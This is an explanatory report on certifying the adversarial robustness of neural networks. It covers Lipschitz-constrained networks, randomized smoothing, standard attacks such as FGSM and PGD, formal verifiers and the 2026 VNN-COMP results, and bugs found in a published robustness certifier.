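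Training normally pulls the weights away from orthogonality, and Brau and colleagues group the remedies by which part of training they change. Regularization adds a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, which is zero only if the weight matrix W is orthogonal. Because training must also reduce the rest of the loss, the weights usually end up only close to orthogonal. Parameterization makes them exactly orthogonal. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ) turns it into an orthogonal one. The formula has to run for every layer at every training step, which takes a lot of computation. Manifold optimization starts with orthogonal weights and changes the update rule so that they stay orthogonal after each training step.

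*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used manifold optimization to train 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters, when most earlier systems had at most 32 million. An exact update requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. But large networks train with small steps, so the first few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough, and computing them adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The small errors accumulate, so the training program removes them once per pass through the data by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

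Convolutions, which apply the same small filter all over an image, were another obstacle. Assuming that the image wraps around at its edges, Hu and colleagues prove that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts some channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

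Activation functions can also make the prediction change less than the bound allows. ReLU never increases the difference between two values, but it erases any difference between two negative values. Brau and colleagues describe an alternative, GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups and so preserves their overall length. They also report a proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

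Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no Lipschitz constant. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope can grow without limit, as the slope of x² does. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Many current models therefore can't get a certificate this way unless their architecture changes.

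For a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, computing a certificate takes one run of the network. The certificate is deterministic, as long as the certifying program doesn't underestimate L, but it may be smaller than the robustness radius. If the score changes at only half the permitted rate between the input and the decision boundary, the certificate covers half the distance. Some researchers train networks whose score has a slope of exactly 1 near the boundary, which makes the certificate equal to the radius there.

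### Training for a large margin

A network can be 1-Lipschitz and still have certificates close to zero, because ordinary training doesn't require the correct class's score to exceed the others by any particular amount. During training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues adds √2 × c × L to every score except that of the correct class, where c is the radius the designer wants. The correct class then has the highest score only if its original score leads by more than √2 × c × L, which is exactly the condition for a certificate of c. The method estimates L at every step, so training can meet the condition by widening the margin or by lowering L. The estimate takes about as much computation as adding one image to each training batch.

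On the small network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The bound also became much tighter, with an attack typically finding perturbations only 1.72 times as long as the certified radius. If c is extremely large, though, the best solution is a function that gives every input the same scores, which is perfectly stable but useless for prediction.

The gains were smaller on a 16-layer network that reads house numbers, where the median certified radius was only 0.029. Under an attack with perturbations of length 0.5, however, the network's accuracy was 55%, compared with 21% for an ordinarily trained version. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was two points lower than that version's. The attack results suggest that the network was much more robust than its certificates could show, although a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap.

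Later training methods focus more precisely on images whose margins are too small. GloRo adds an "abstain" class whose score is always √2 × L × ε above the best rival's, so the network names an ordinary class only when its certificate reaches ε. Logit annealing reduces the training incentive to increase margins that are already large enough. With L fixed, a network can't raise all its margins by scaling up its scores, so increasing the margin of an image that is already safe may leave other images with smaller margins.

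### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing bounds the slope of a classifier without changing its architecture, by averaging its predictions over random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier. They define a smoothed classifier that returns whichever class the base classifier predicts most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. Nobody can compute the exact vote shares for a deep network, so the certificate relies on samples:

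1. Add random noise to the input 100 times, run the base classifier on each noisy copy, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run the base classifier on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Use the count to calculate p, a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

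The second step needs fresh copies because reusing the first ones would preserve any lucky advantage of the class that won the first vote.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified L2 radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 at p = 0.9, 0.13 at p = 0.6, and zero at p = 0.5. To get a lower bound of 0.99, the candidate needs about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes.

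The formula comes from a worst-case argument. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise cloud, and with it the votes. All that the certificate assumes about the base classifier is that it assigns at least a share p of the original cloud to the candidate class. Cohen and colleagues show that, of all classifiers with this property, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, its vote share for the candidate is

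Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves the candidate with at least 90.8% of the votes, and one of length 1 leaves it with at least 62.8%. At 1.16 the guaranteed share drops to one half, so the guarantee ends. Earlier proofs for the same construction gave smaller radii. No proof can give a larger radius from p alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary changes its prediction just beyond R.

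The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On an image with 3,072 values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, which is 24 times the certified radius of 1.16. A classifier trained only on clean images usually fails on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. A larger σ allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

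Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, improved the training by adding perturbations found to fool the smoothed classifier to the training images. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their best classifier abstained on 3.3% of images when certifying, compared with 15.2% for Cohen and colleagues' classifier.

### Why smoothing is a Lipschitz bound

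Salman and colleagues derive the radius a second way, which shows that smoothing limits the slope just as a 1-Lipschitz network does. They apply Φ⁻¹ to each class's share of the votes and prove that the resulting score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. The bound holds even if the base classifier's scores change extremely fast, because averaging over the noise smooths out those changes.

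With σ = 0.5 the constant is 2. If the candidate has 99% of the votes and its only rival has 1%, their transformed scores are 2.33 and −2.33, a gap of 4.65. The candidate's score can fall by 2 per unit of distance while the rival's rises by 2, so closing the gap takes a distance of at least 4.65/4, which again gives 1.16. (The factor is 2 here instead of √2 because the constant limits each score separately, so both can move at full speed at once.)

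Salman and colleagues also bound the slope of the untransformed vote shares, but that bound would give a radius of only 0.31 in this example. Vote shares can change quickly near one half but only slowly near 0 or 1, and a single constant for the untransformed shares does not account for this difference.

### The confidence level and the cost

Unlike a certificate from a Lipschitz network, a smoothing certificate can be wrong by chance. Cohen and colleagues allow a 0.1% probability that the procedure returns a radius within which the smoothed classifier is not actually robust. That risk is small for one image, but certifying a million camera frames at this level could produce up to about a thousand overstated radii. A stricter confidence level is possible, and their ImageNet results changed little when they varied it.

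The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same vote, the true share might be slightly below 100%, so the largest radius the procedure can return is about 3.8σ. With 100 copies, the limit is about 1.5σ. Each further gain in radius needs many more samples.

Certifying one image on a graphics card of the time took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (*RRISE*, 2026) calculate from this that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 hours. Newer hardware is faster, but 100,000 runs per camera frame still take too long for a moving car.

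Making a prediction without certifying a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which may push the vote so close to a tie that the system abstains, even though the smoothed classifier's true prediction hasn't changed. A system that uses smoothing therefore needs a safe response to an abstention.

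The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If engineers certify that classifier offline and then install the base network in the car to save time, the guarantee doesn't cover the installed network.

RRISE tries to avoid repeated sampling by training a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote shares from one clean image. Park and colleagues compare its predictions with sampled votes on a separate calibration set and work out how much to subtract from the predicted share so that it rarely exceeds the true one. A single run then gives both a class and a radius. In their tests, the certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method's, and after about 100,000 images RRISE had saved as much computation as the extra training used.

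The RRISE guarantee is weaker than that of Cohen and colleagues, whose procedure is right with 99.9% probability for any given input because the only randomness is in the noise. The RRISE guarantee is an average over inputs from the same source as the calibration set, so errors could concentrate on one kind of image, such as night scenes, and an attacker's inputs don't come from that source. The theorem also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which keeps its prediction throughout the ball. The car would run the surrogate, whose prediction might change inside the ball.

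### Stable predictions and correct ones

A classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite robustness radius everywhere, and smoothing would certify it at the largest radius the samples allow. Certified accuracy therefore counts an input only if the prediction is correct as well as certified. Testers can check correctness because they know the labels of their test images, but a car has no such labels for the images it classifies on the road.

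Li (2026) reports a similar result in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. Network intrusion detectors classify traffic as normal or as a type of attack, and Li tested two language models that do this from a text description of each connection. On test data with three equally common classes, one model without noise training had a certified accuracy of 33.3%, which is what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. After training on noisy data, its certified accuracy was 82%.

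A certificate can show that an attack did not change the prediction, even when the correct label is unknown. A deployed system has only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If that image has a certified radius of at least ε and the attacker changed the original by at most ε, then the original lies inside the certified ball. The model would therefore have made the same prediction without the attack, though that prediction may be wrong.

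The Lipschitz constant of a network holds everywhere, but the margin changes from input to input, so each camera frame needs its own certificate.

### Converting between norms

A certificate for one norm implies only a weak one for another. For an input with n values, a perturbation's L2 length is between its L∞ size and √n times that size, and it reaches the upper limit when every value changes by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55.4, and a change at the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74. An L2 radius of 0.5 covers every L∞ change only up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255, little more than a quarter of that limit. To cover 8/255 by smoothing with σ = 0.5, a classifier would need a vote share of at least 99.975%. Confirming that share would take about 27,000 noisy copies, even if they all got the same vote.

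The gap widens with image size. For 224 by 224 pixels, √n is 388, and an L2 radius of 0.5 doesn't cover a change of even one 8-bit step to every value. Conversely, an L∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.031, because an L2 attacker could put the whole change into a single value.

Converting an L2 guarantee into an L∞ guarantee can still be worthwhile when the L∞ limit is small. Salman and colleagues used an L2 radius of 0.435 to certify CIFAR-10 images against L∞ changes of up to 2/255, and they certified more images than the best earlier method for that limit.

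Li's study shows how the mismatch affects a security claim. The attacker can change between 14 and 27 features of a connection, such as packet sizes, each by up to 0.05 on a normalized scale. That is an L∞ limit, but smoothing gives L2 certificates. An L2 radius of 0.05 covers L∞ changes only up to about 0.010 to 0.013, and covering the full 0.05 takes a radius between 0.187 and 0.260. Li states this openly and reports certified accuracy at both radii:

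| Test data and model | Features the attacker controls | L2 radius needed | Certified at L2 radius 0.05 | Certified at the radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 14 | 0.187 | 76.2% | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 14 | 0.187 | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 25 | 0.250 | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 25 | 0.250 | 100% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3-8B | 27 | 0.260 | 75.6% | 65.5% |
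| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | 27 | 0.260 | 69.0% | 64.9% |

A reader who mistook the radius of 0.05 for the attacker's limit of 0.05 would overestimate the certified accuracy by up to 17 percentage points. Each figure comes from only 120 to 168 test samples, so small differences between rows mean little. The models for RT-IoT2022 needed twice as many noisy training copies as the others. With the standard number of copies, their certified accuracies at a radius of 0.05 were 4% and 10%.

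Li's method adds noise only to the features the attacker controls. With the same LLaMA3 model on CIC-IDS-2018, noise on all features made the classifier abstain on 68% of samples, compared with 8% for the restricted noise. Most of that advantage arose because the model had been trained only with the restricted noise. When Li trained a separate model with noise on all features, the restricted method's lead in certified accuracy shrank from 72 points to 19, and on HIKARI-2021 the separately trained LLaMA3 model did better than the restricted one.

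Running a language model is slow, so Li used only 200 noisy copies per sample. With σ = 0.25, this caps every certified radius at about 0.456. The study's threat model also includes attackers who can change each feature by 0.15. Certifying a sample against them requires a radius of at least 0.56, which is impossible at this noise level, however stable the model is. A larger σ raises the cap, which reaches 1.83 at σ = 1.

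Some features are flags in the packet header, which are either 0 or 1, and the study lists them among the features an attacker can set at will. Flipping a flag is a change of size 1. With σ = 0.25, this is more than twice the largest radius the procedure can certify, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who flips even one flag. Li nevertheless argues that the certificates are conservative for flags, because no perturbation within the reported radii is large enough to flip one.

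## How is the robustness radius of a trained network found?

For most trained networks, researchers cannot calculate the robustness radius at an input directly, so they bound it, using successful attacks for upper bounds and proofs for lower bounds. A failed attack gives neither bound, since a better attack might succeed within the same radius.

Lipschitz certificates and smoothing provide proofs of robustness for networks that designers have built or modified for that purpose. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a network's robustness without modifying it.

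### A network with two neurons

Both bounds are easy to follow on a network with two inputs and two neurons:

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5.

The network predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. At the input (1, 0), each ReLU outputs 1, so the score is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

If neither input moves by more than 0.5, both sums stay at or above zero and ReLU leaves them unchanged. The score then simplifies to 2x₂ + 0.5. Its lowest value within an L∞ distance of ε is 0.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.25, so the robustness radius at this input is exactly 0.25.

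This shortcut works because neither neuron switches off near the input. In a large network, thousands of neurons may switch on or off inside the ball, and each switch changes the formula for the score.

### Searching for adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It uses the loss, a number that rises as the prediction gets worse, and the loss's gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. The attack moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

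x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

At (1, 0), the score of the two-neuron network doesn't depend on x₁ and rises with x₂, so FGSM leaves x₁ unchanged and lowers x₂ by ε. With ε = 0.3, it reaches (1, −0.3), where the score is −0.1, so the radius is at most 0.3. With ε = 0.5, it also succeeds, but gives a looser upper bound of 0.5. Since FGSM always uses the full ε, the size of its perturbation is a poor estimate of the radius.

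A deep network's gradient changes as the input changes, so one long step can go in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each. If a step leaves the ε-ball, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside it, which under L∞ means limiting the change in each input value to at most ε. Testers often repeat PGD from several random starting points in the ball. The seven-step and twenty-step attacks on the network of Mądry and colleagues were PGD attacks.

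Minimum-norm attacks look for the closest adversarial example instead of any example within a fixed ε. DeepFool approximates the network as linear at the current point, moves to the decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the length of the perturbation plus a penalty that falls to zero once the wrong class has the highest score. HopSkipJump needs only the predicted class. It starts from an input the model already misclassifies and moves along the boundary towards the original.

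Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, turned PGD into a minimum-norm attack by taking very small steps and stopping as soon as the prediction changed. The step size limits the accuracy of the result. On the two-neuron network, the attack would stop at 0.3 with steps of 0.1 and at 0.26 with steps of 0.01. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 images, they used steps of 0.0003, about a thirteenth of the gap between adjacent 8-bit pixel values. They then ran a second attack on each image and kept the smaller perturbation. For L2, the second attack was Carlini and Wagner's, which took about 40 times as long as PGD on an ordinarily trained network.

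The quality of the software also affected the results. Siedel and colleagues took their attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular library. Its versions of DeepFool and iterative FGSM often returned much larger perturbations than necessary, although both attacks are meant to find small ones. A tester who relied on them would have overestimated the radius.

Measuring the distance to an adversarial example can also reveal differences that a test at a single ε misses. At ε = 8/255, PGD reduced one network's accuracy to 0% and reduced another's, trained with random noise and other image changes, to 1.4%. But the average L∞ distance was about twice as large for the second network, at 0.0102 compared with 0.0052, or about 2.6 steps on the 8-bit pixel scale compared with 1.3.

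### Why some defences only seemed to work

Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in the field. Researchers propose a defence and show that it stops the known attacks, but stronger or better-tuned attacks then weaken it. The usual reason is that an attack can fail either because the ball contains no adversarial example or because the search missed one.

A defence can make the search fail without moving the decision boundary. Suppose a developer multiplies the score of the two-neuron network by 1,000. The radius at (1, 0) is still 0.25, but the score there is now 500, so a computer rounds the probability of class A to exactly 1. The loss calculated from this probability has zero gradient around the input, so an attack that starts there has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attack that uses the raw score instead of the probability succeeds immediately.

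Defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's scores very large, failed in a similar way. Earlier attacks rarely succeeded against it, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which work on the raw scores, succeeded every time. Other defences add random noise or a processing step that has no useful gradient. An attacker can often get around these by averaging over the noise or replacing the step with a smooth approximation.

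AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, makes such mistakes less likely by running four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth changes random squares of the image and needs no gradients, so masking gradients doesn't stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and an unusual defence may need to be tested with an attack designed against it.

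Even a well-built attack can miss adversarial examples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 artificial problems. Its designers hid counterexamples in some of the problems, in places where PGD has difficulty finding them. The winning verifier found 45 counterexamples, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that relies on PGD to find them, found none.

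### Proving that no adversarial example exists

The cheapest proofs use interval bounds. The verifier starts with the range of each input value and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. For the two-neuron network at (1, 0), x₁ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and x₂ between −ε and ε. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ therefore lie between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε. The score is lowest if the first neuron has its lowest value and the second its highest:

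(1 − 2ε) − (1 + 2ε) + 0.5 = 0.5 − 4ε.

This reaches zero at ε = 0.125, so interval bounds certify only half of the true radius. The first neuron is lowest when x₁ and x₂ are both low, while the second is highest when x₁ is high and x₂ is low. No single input meets both conditions, but interval bounds combine the two ranges as if the neurons had separate inputs. In a deep network, this error can grow with every layer.

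Linear bounds account for the inputs that neurons share. The verifier bounds each neuron above and below with linear formulas in the inputs instead of a fixed range, so x₁ cancels out when it subtracts one neuron from the other. At (1, 0), this gives the exact radius of 0.25, because both neurons stay on.

Linear bounds become inexact when a neuron can be either on or off in the ball. At the input (0, 1), the same network's score is 1.5. If ε = 1, x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 2, so x₁ + x₂ runs from −1 to 3 and x₁ − x₂ from −3 to 1. Interval bounds show only that the score is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which doesn't prove that the network is robust at this radius.

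A linear verifier encloses the ReLU function between straight lines. For z between −3 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 3)/4 and at least αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the score is −1 with α = 1 for the first neuron, −0.5 with α = 0, and −0.25 with α = ¼, but no slope gives a proof here. Choosing the slopes well still raises the lower bound, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, adjusts them automatically.

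### Exact search

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, the verifier can split on whether the second neuron is on:

- If x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, the second neuron outputs 0. The first can't output less than 0, so the score is at least 0.5.
- If x₁ − x₂ is positive, then x₁ is larger than x₂, which is at least 0. Both neurons are on, the score is 2x₂ + 0.5, and again it is at least 0.5.

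The score is positive in both cases, so the network is robust at (0, 1) for ε = 1. If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again on another neuron. Some verifiers split the input ranges instead, which works well when there are few inputs.

Mixed-integer programming handles the same choice with a general-purpose optimisation program. Each undecided neuron gets a variable that can only be 0 (off) or 1 (on). Linear inequalities describe the rest of the network, and the program searches for the lowest possible score. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. They try combinations of neuron states and check whether any input in the ball could produce them. When a combination is impossible, a solver such as NeuralSAT records the conflict as a new rule and skips every other combination with the same conflict.

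Given enough time, a complete verifier finds a counterexample whenever the network isn't robust. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Complete verification is difficult because k undecided neurons can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, are tiny by current standards, but their 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations.

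Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. For one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the designer turned 100 logic puzzles into ReLU networks, built so that a counterexample exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast in this sense on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

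NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so some networks can still be easy to verify. Four of the competing verifiers solved all 100 puzzles. But NP-completeness does explain why a small change to a network or to ε can turn a problem that a verifier solves in seconds into one it doesn't finish.

A verifier answers a yes-or-no question about one ε. To find the radius, engineers can use bisection, which halves the uncertainty with each answer. For the two-neuron network at (1, 0), interval bounds give a lower bound of 0.125 and FGSM an upper bound of 0.3:

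1. At the midpoint, 0.2125, the verifier finds a proof, so the radius is at least 0.2125.
2. Halfway between 0.2125 and 0.3, at 0.25625, it finds a counterexample, so the radius is less than that.
3. At the next midpoint, 0.234375, it finds a proof.

After three calls, the radius must lie between 0.234 and 0.256. Ten more would narrow the range to a width of about 0.00002. The method works because a network that is robust for one ε is also robust for every smaller one. With an incomplete verifier, an "unknown" result does not establish an upper bound on the radius, so the engineers find only the largest ε for which this verifier can prove robustness.

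### What verifiers could solve in 2026

VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same problems with similarly priced hardware. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Most were about robustness, and some were about other properties, such as the stability of a controller. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Benchmarks counted equally, and the best verifier on each received 100 points.

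α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 points. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, of which 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved problems and 2,279 points. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. SuperSimple, which uses PGD and linear bounds but never splits a problem into cases, solved 46%.

These totals hide large differences between benchmarks. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on eight of them.

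| Benchmark | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image network | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image network | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks trained to be certifiable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
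| Traffic-sign networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, though some allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, with only two or three layers and an ε of 1/255, but more than a third of those problems remained undecided.

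No verifier proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties. These networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 so that they can run on small devices, and the properties use five perturbation sizes from 1 to 15, presumably in 8-bit steps. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the properties, so in most cases there was no proof because the network was not robust.

The percentages don't apply to whole test sets, because the designers chose the problems to be informative. For the transformers, they removed images that a simple method could verify and images on which PGD had found an adversarial example. For the networks trained to be certifiable, they deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

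On the full test sets for those last networks (six networks, 10,000 images each), α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the images. The worst case was a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, which had a certified accuracy of 60.3% and another 14.3% of images undecided. Because of the time limit, its robust accuracy is known only to lie between 60.3% and 74.6%.

### How far apart the bounds are

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov compared their attack distances with the CLEVER score, a popular estimate of the lower bound. CLEVER samples batches of random points around the input and records the steepest gradient in each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's upper endpoint to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. The score is the margin divided by this constant.

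This would be a certificate if the estimated constant were never too low, but sampling can't guarantee that. Suppose the network is very steep in a region that fills a millionth of the ball. Even 512,000 random points would all miss this region about 60% of the time, and the fitted curve would then not reflect it. Attacks look for such regions. Gradient masking can also make CLEVER overestimate the radius, because it makes the sampled gradients small even though the boundary is close.

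Siedel and colleagues tested CLEVER on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 500 batches of 1,024 points for each image. The last column of the table gives the share of images whose CLEVER score exceeded the distance to a known adversarial example and so can't have been a valid lower bound.

| Network and norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Score proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, L2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
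| Ordinary training, L∞ | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Random image changes in training, L2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Random image changes in training, L∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 1.78 | 0.40 | 14% |

For the network trained with random image changes, the average "lower bound" under L∞ was higher than the average upper bound. Siedel and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to be smooth at random points, which are the only ones CLEVER examines. The shares in the last column are minimums, since a stronger attack might have disproved more of the scores.

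More sampling reduced the errors, but slowly. With 5 batches of 5 points, the calculation took about 15 minutes, and 37% of the L2 scores for the ordinary network were provably wrong. Reducing that share to 15% took 18.5 hours. CLEVER scores can also be far too low. Under L1, the ordinary network had a mean score of 0.18 and a mean attack distance of 3.66.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, measured the gap for a network that predicts a number, the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, instead of a class. The radius is the L2 distance within which the prediction can't change by more than 10 degrees. They computed the lower bound with a form of randomized smoothing that also uses the slope of the smoothed prediction and how much the base network's outputs vary under the noise. They found the upper bound by running PGD on the smoothed network.

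On 82 of 100 test images, the attack radius was on average 3.41 times the certified radius. The mean attack radius was 0.504 and the mean certified radius was 0.146. On the other 18 images, PGD reached its search limit of 5.0 without moving the prediction far enough, and Zhang and Frank left these images out of the average. The ratios for these images would have been much higher, so 3.41 understates the gap over all 100.

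A ratio of 3.41 could mean that the certificate is too cautious, that the attack missed a shorter perturbation, or both. Finding out which requires a better proof or a better attack.

The gap can be very small when developers train a network to be certified. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used such a network for handwritten digits, with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons. At an L2 distance of 0.3, they certified the predictions on 95.74% of 10,000 test images. Several attacks together gave an upper bound on the share of robust predictions that was only 1.72 percentage points higher. The two bounds settle whether the predictions are robust at this ε for at least 98% of the images.

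### How a certificate can be false

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee only if the program that issues it is correct. Tobler and colleagues examined the published certifier for GloRo, the training method that adds an "abstain" class, and found three flaws in the code. Each could make it certify predictions that weren't robust.

The first was a bug in the calculation of Lipschitz constants that affected layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with an accuracy of 98.45%. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancelled out, so the network's predictions and its true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same. But the certifier calculated a tiny constant and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 distance of 1.58. Attacks within that distance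 succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy can't be higher than about 13%.

The second flaw was in the final check, which accepted any output whose scores were all equal. An input that produces equal scores lies on the decision boundary, so its radius is zero, but the program certified it for every ε. An attacker with access to the network can search for an input that makes all the scores zero, and Tobler and colleagues did this for three image classifiers.

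The third came from rounding. Computers usually store a limited number of digits for each value, so a product of very small weights can round to zero. The certifier then calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0, which implies that no perturbation of any size can change the prediction.

Even if these flaws were fixed, the certifier could still overstate the radius, because its method can underestimate a layer's Lipschitz constant. Like many such programs, it uses power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer's matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. The constant is the largest possible stretch, so an estimate from any particular vector can be too low but never too high. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first of two values by 3 and leaves the second unchanged has a constant of 3. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration gives 2.236, then 2.984, then 2.9998. A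 program that stopped at the first estimate would overstate the certified radius by 34%. If it started from (0, 1), its estimate would stay at 1 no matter how many iterations it ran.

Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and finally takes further roots to undo the multiplications. For the same matrix, its successive estimates are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.0001. Because the estimates are never too low, the certified radius is still valid if the iteration stops early, though smaller.

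They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code, and used exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. Their program certified 95.74% of the digit images, almost as many as the unverified method (95.76%), but it needed much more computation. Calculating the constants took about 20 minutes for a network that classifies pictures of clothing and hours for a CIFAR-10 network, though checking each prediction afterwards took about 8 milliseconds.

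The proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that most networks add in each layer), and it takes a few standard theorems of linear algebra as given. It also assumes the network computes in exact arithmetic, whereas deployed networks normally round. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some rounding problems remain.

The same problem affects verifiers. Near a decision boundary, two programs can run the same network on the same input and get different predictions because they add numbers in a different order. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues point out that a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could then both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it still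 earns points, but the organisers no longer use it to declare another verifier's proof wrong.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer in the main track. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new entry called Agate had 955. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

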